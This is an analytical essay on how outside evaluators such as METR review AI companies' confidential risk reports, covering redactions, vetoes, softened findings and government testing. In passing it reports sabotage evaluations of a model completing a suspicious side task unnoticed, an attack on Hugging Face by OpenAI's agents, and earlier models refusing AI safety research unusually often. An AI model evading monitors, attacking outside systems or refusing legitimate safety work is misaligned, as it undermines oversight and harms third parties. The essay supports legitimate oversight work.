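Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees to show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The threshold was roughly that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met it.

According to the model's system card, three employees had originally thought this was likely, and two had thought it was already possible. Anthropic went back to all five and reported that each had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model.

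Anthropic privately told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that 15 employees put the model's chance of meeting the threshold below 50%, and one had not given a direct answer.

A careful member of the public could have noticed that five people had changed their answers and wondered whether Anthropic had pressured them. Finding the missing answer required private information. METR received summaries of the follow-up conversations and saw no sign of strong pressure, but it did not read the conversations themselves.

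METR also saw the survey questions. The lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% would have had to tick the same box as one who put it at 49%, so even if every employee had ticked it, the result would have been weak evidence of low risk.

The wording of that question would have been useless to an attacker, so Anthropic could have published it. Confidential review can therefore uncover material that should never have been confidential. A reviewer of biological tests might similarly find that a report left out the number of attempts or an odd grading rule, and could recommend publishing it.

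In its summary of the review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but thought the evidence in the report was not enough to establish this. METR was reassured by its own tests of the model and by the lack of credible reports that the model had automated a field of research after months of public use.

This kind of reassurance works less well for biology. A company that automated its research would probably boast about it, whereas someone who used a model to plan an attack would try to hide it. A reviewer of biological risks would therefore have to rely more on the developer's private evidence, so the quality of the reviewer's access matters more.

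A developer's private answers to reviewers can also raise new doubts. Anthropic had reported how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It later told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic let METR publish this, even though it reflected poorly on the company.

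### Judging what a company removed

METR's review of the sabotage report is a detailed example of an outsider checking a company's redactions. Anthropic gave METR the full text and its five proposed redactions on 11 February 2026. A footnote marked each redaction in the public version.

METR judged them on four points:

- the general nature and extent of the redactions
- whether it agreed with the reasons that Anthropic gave in public
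- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's interest in openness
- whether the hidden text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report

Anthropic labelled four of the redactions as protection of intellectual property. METR broadly accepted this, although one of the four passages was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. Anthropic gave public safety as the reason for the fifth. METR thought "public safety and operational security" would have been more accurate.

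METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought Anthropic could safely have published some of the information in one of them. The hidden text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

A reader can learn from this assessment, without seeing the redacted text, that most of the redactions were made for commercial reasons, that the single safety label was a little too narrow, and that a critic who had read everything did not think the company was hiding the main weakness in its argument. An outside biosecurity expert could write the same kind of assessment of a biological report, and it would be about as safe to publish.

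However, METR judged only the marked redactions. Anthropic had also given METR information in private correspondence that was not in the report at all, and METR did not consider whether the report should have included each piece.

This limit was more serious in METR's review of the section on automated research. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions there, but the section relied heavily on private evidence, including internal tests and the staff survey. METR did not judge whether it was appropriate to leave out this evidence, which readers would need to check the section.

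In biological model reports, developers usually leave out test questions and grading rubrics without blacking anything out, so a reviewer who checks only the redactions would not review them. The reviewer's instructions would have to cover omissions too.

### Who can change or stop the public report

Anthropic had the right to veto both of METR's reviews but did not use it. It also allowed METR to say publicly throughout that the reviews were under way. METR rephrased one minor point about the sabotage report to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and it told readers that the missing detail did not affect its main conclusions. METR wants future agreements to allow the company to make redactions but not give it a general veto.

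METR also published two versions of each review. After reading METR's first draft on the sabotage report, Anthropic revised the report, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. Readers of both versions can see that the original report had these problems and that outside criticism helped fix them. METR recommends that readers of its review of automated research start with the original version, where it rates the miscounted survey answer as a significant issue.

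OpenAI has had more control over some reviews. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of it. OpenAI had a reason to check the text because it had shared sensitive information. But communications staff are better placed to judge whether a sentence is embarrassing than whether it is dangerous. For a review of biological tests, a biosecurity expert should decide what can be published and give the evaluator a reason.

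Evaluators whose reports need a company's approval can sometimes still explain what the company removed. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, METR employee Lucas Sato listed the redactions in a public comment. They included details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. He wrote that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions.

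After their 2026 pilot inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. CNA reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and that the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. They had deeper access to OpenAI's systems than an ordinary model test provides, but less freedom to tell readers what was missing. Both organisations expected future reviews to be more transparent.

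The four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR acknowledged limits to this independence. Until it approved the use of its private information, a company could leave the project without any announcement. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR told readers about this only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.

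METR needed good relationships with the companies, and this affected which redactions it chose to resist. A reader who commented on the report argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main findings. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

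### Blocking a report and softening it

Pressure to soften a report can mislead readers more than a veto can, even though a veto looks like the worst term a company could ask for. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose outside reviewers check 100 models, 20 of which have a serious flaw. They find the flaw in 16 and miss it in four. They approve those four along with the 80 sound models, so 84 models get a favourable review.

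| What companies do with the 16 unfavourable reviews | Favourable reviews published | Flawed models among them | Chance that an approved model is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let reviewers publish them | 84 | 4 | 5% |
| Block all of them | 84 | 4 | 5% |
| Get reviewers to soften half until they look favourable | 92 | 12 | 13% |

Blocking bad reviews does harm by making the 16 flawed models look the same as models that nobody examined, since neither group has a published review. The good reviews remain just as reliable. If the company had to announce every review when it began, the public could tell the two groups apart, because readers would notice that a report had never appeared and could ask why.

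Anthropic's veto was less harmful than it might seem, because METR could still tell people that the reviews were taking place. It is harder for the public to detect when a company silently withdraws from the Frontier Risk Report. If a fifth company had joined and then dropped out, readers might never have known.

Under any of these agreements, outsiders can't easily tell whether an evaluator has softened its findings. The best protection is probably for evaluators to publish the exact terms, as METR did for the Frontier Risk Report, and to have enough other work that they can risk annoying a company.

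### Whether anyone checks the repair

A confidential report can still be valuable, because the company can fix the problems it describes. But the public then has to take the company's word that it has fixed them. After the pilot, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the problems affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but they had not verified this when they published their summary.

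SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra were better in this respect because the people who found the weakness also tested the new version. METR likewise read Anthropic's revised sabotage report before withdrawing its objections. Both could tell readers that something had changed without publishing hazardous details.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer publish a response to an outside assessment that lists the recommendations it will adopt and how it will carry them out, then report periodically on its progress. For a biological weakness, the public list might have to be vague, but the developer could still disclose how many serious problems remained open and whether the evaluator had confirmed each repair.

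Evaluators also need enough access to do the checking, and even those who work inside a company may see only a small part of it. In their separate investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days. They could not question the model involved or directly use data from the relevant computer systems. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

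### Few outsiders have checked Anthropic's biological reasoning

METR did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February Risk Report, saying it lacked the expertise to investigate such questions in depth. It has since reviewed two sections of the August edition, on misalignment and automated research, but again did not cover biology.

Anthropic's rules for external reviews would suit a biological review well. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and nobody involved in the review may have a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. Each section of the report must go to at least one reviewer, and Anthropic may divide the sections among reviewers with different expertise. Anthropic would withhold text from reviewers only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and it would ask them to publish their comments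 within 30 days.

That deadline may be too short. METR took almost two months, from 6 March to 27 April, to review just one section of the report, on automated research. A biosecurity reviewer who wanted to check the test questions as well as the argument might need at least as long.

The larger problem is that Anthropic has to arrange such a review for biology alone only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Anthropic (2026) gave the trust this power on 29 April. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) wrote that the trust had not used it for the August report by the time that came out, and that he thought the trust should use it next time.

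thezvi was pleasantly surprised by how much Anthropic had disclosed, but he added a condition: "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". A member of the public can only presume this. A reviewer with the full text could check at least whether the redactions hid anything worse, although a finding that Anthropic had left out of the report altogether might escape the reviewer too.

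The August report disclosed a lapse in Anthropic's biological filters on its human feedback platforms, a kind of lapse that ordinary testing can miss. An evaluator who tested the same models through Anthropic's usual interface could have found the filters working. To notice the gap, the evaluator would have had to ask where else people could use the models and check whether the filters ran there. Charnock and colleagues argue more generally that tests through an external interface cannot show how a model fits into the company's own systems.

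People without special access can still contribute. MCNAIR used public information to examine Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. As far as the group knew, the newest automated test for that threshold first appeared in the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, so outsiders could question whether its tests were keeping up with its models.

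MCNAIR could not judge from the system card alone whether the private test questions were good, but it could identify a gap that a confidential reviewer should investigate. Public criticism and confidential review would work best together if reviewers had to answer outsiders' main questions and could do so without revealing the hidden evidence.

### Government tests that the public hears little about

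A government institute has an advantage as a confidential reviewer because it does not depend on AI companies for money. But the public learns very little from its review if the government keeps both the rules and the results secret.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked AI companies to let the federal government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. That is more time than SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra. Officials finished the testing framework by the start of August. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, they had not published it in September.

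The arrangement is voluntary, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". The public could not tell from his statement whether the tests covered biology, what result would have worried officials, or whether OpenAI changed anything afterwards.

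Officials would have good reason to keep very specific thresholds and test questions secret, but that reason doesn't extend to how long the government gets to test a model, which general subjects the tests cover or what happens when a model does badly. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, asked the White House to release the framework, arguing that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

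The US Commerce Department also removed information it had already published. On 5 May 2026 it announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would give government scientists new models to test before release. Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) that the announcement page had disappeared by the following Monday. The link later led to the website of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which runs the tests.

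Reuters could not establish why the page had disappeared, and the department did not immediately respond to its questions. The explanation may have been ordinary, such as a mistake in the announcement or a reorganised website. The names of three companies that had agreed to government tests would not help anyone make a weapon, so if officials removed the page for security reasons, they were using a very broad idea of what is dangerous.

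The UK AI Security Institute's work is somewhat more visible. The public knows that the institute tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, and companies sometimes share its findings. For example, Anthropic's sabotage report says, in a passage quoted in METR's review, that earlier models refused to help with AI safety research especially often in the institute's tests. But Britain has not always been the more open of the two countries about biology, as the two institutes' tests of OpenAI's o1 showed.

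A government could publish much more than the White House has without revealing any biology. SecureBio has published the dates when it received the model, reported its first findings, received new versions and finished its work. It also disclosed which safeguards were on and that OpenAI changed the model after hearing about a problem. A government institute could publish the same facts about each biological review and keep the questions, prompts and answers secret.

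### How much the risk of leaks justifies

Developers' worries about outsiders are reasonable. Reuters reported in October 2026 that AI companies feared evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. Charnock and colleagues accept that people on site are likely to come across sensitive material, sometimes by accident. They also mention the worry that evaluators will discover misconduct and expose the company to legal trouble or damage its reputation.

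A company can reduce the risk of leaks by controlling what evaluators take away, without controlling their conclusions. In OpenAI's pilot, staff accompanied the evaluators on site, and the evaluators used OpenAI's own devices, which "never left the premises". METR published its approach to protecting confidential information in February 2026.

A rule that stops evaluators from mentioning redactions adds little protection against leaks. If they wrote that OpenAI had removed two passages for security reasons, readers still wouldn't know what the passages contained. Bostrom warns that a visible gap can tell an adversary where to look. That is some concern when a redaction sits in the middle of a detailed biological argument, but much less when readers already know that a short summary stands in for 61 private pages.

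Anthropic likewise says in its policy that when an external review is compulsory, it would not hide text from the reviewers merely because the text was sensitive or "to reduce the risk of a leak". The company evidently thinks it can choose reviewers it trusts with the full report. This makes it harder for other developers to argue that no outsider could safely read theirs.

For biology, the model may be a bigger worry than the report. SecureBio used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards, and anyone who stole SecureBio's login details might have been able to ask that version for help. Precautions such as expiring accounts are worth some inconvenience to evaluators. The danger might even justify a shorter period of access to the unprotected version, as long as evaluators can return to test the fixes.
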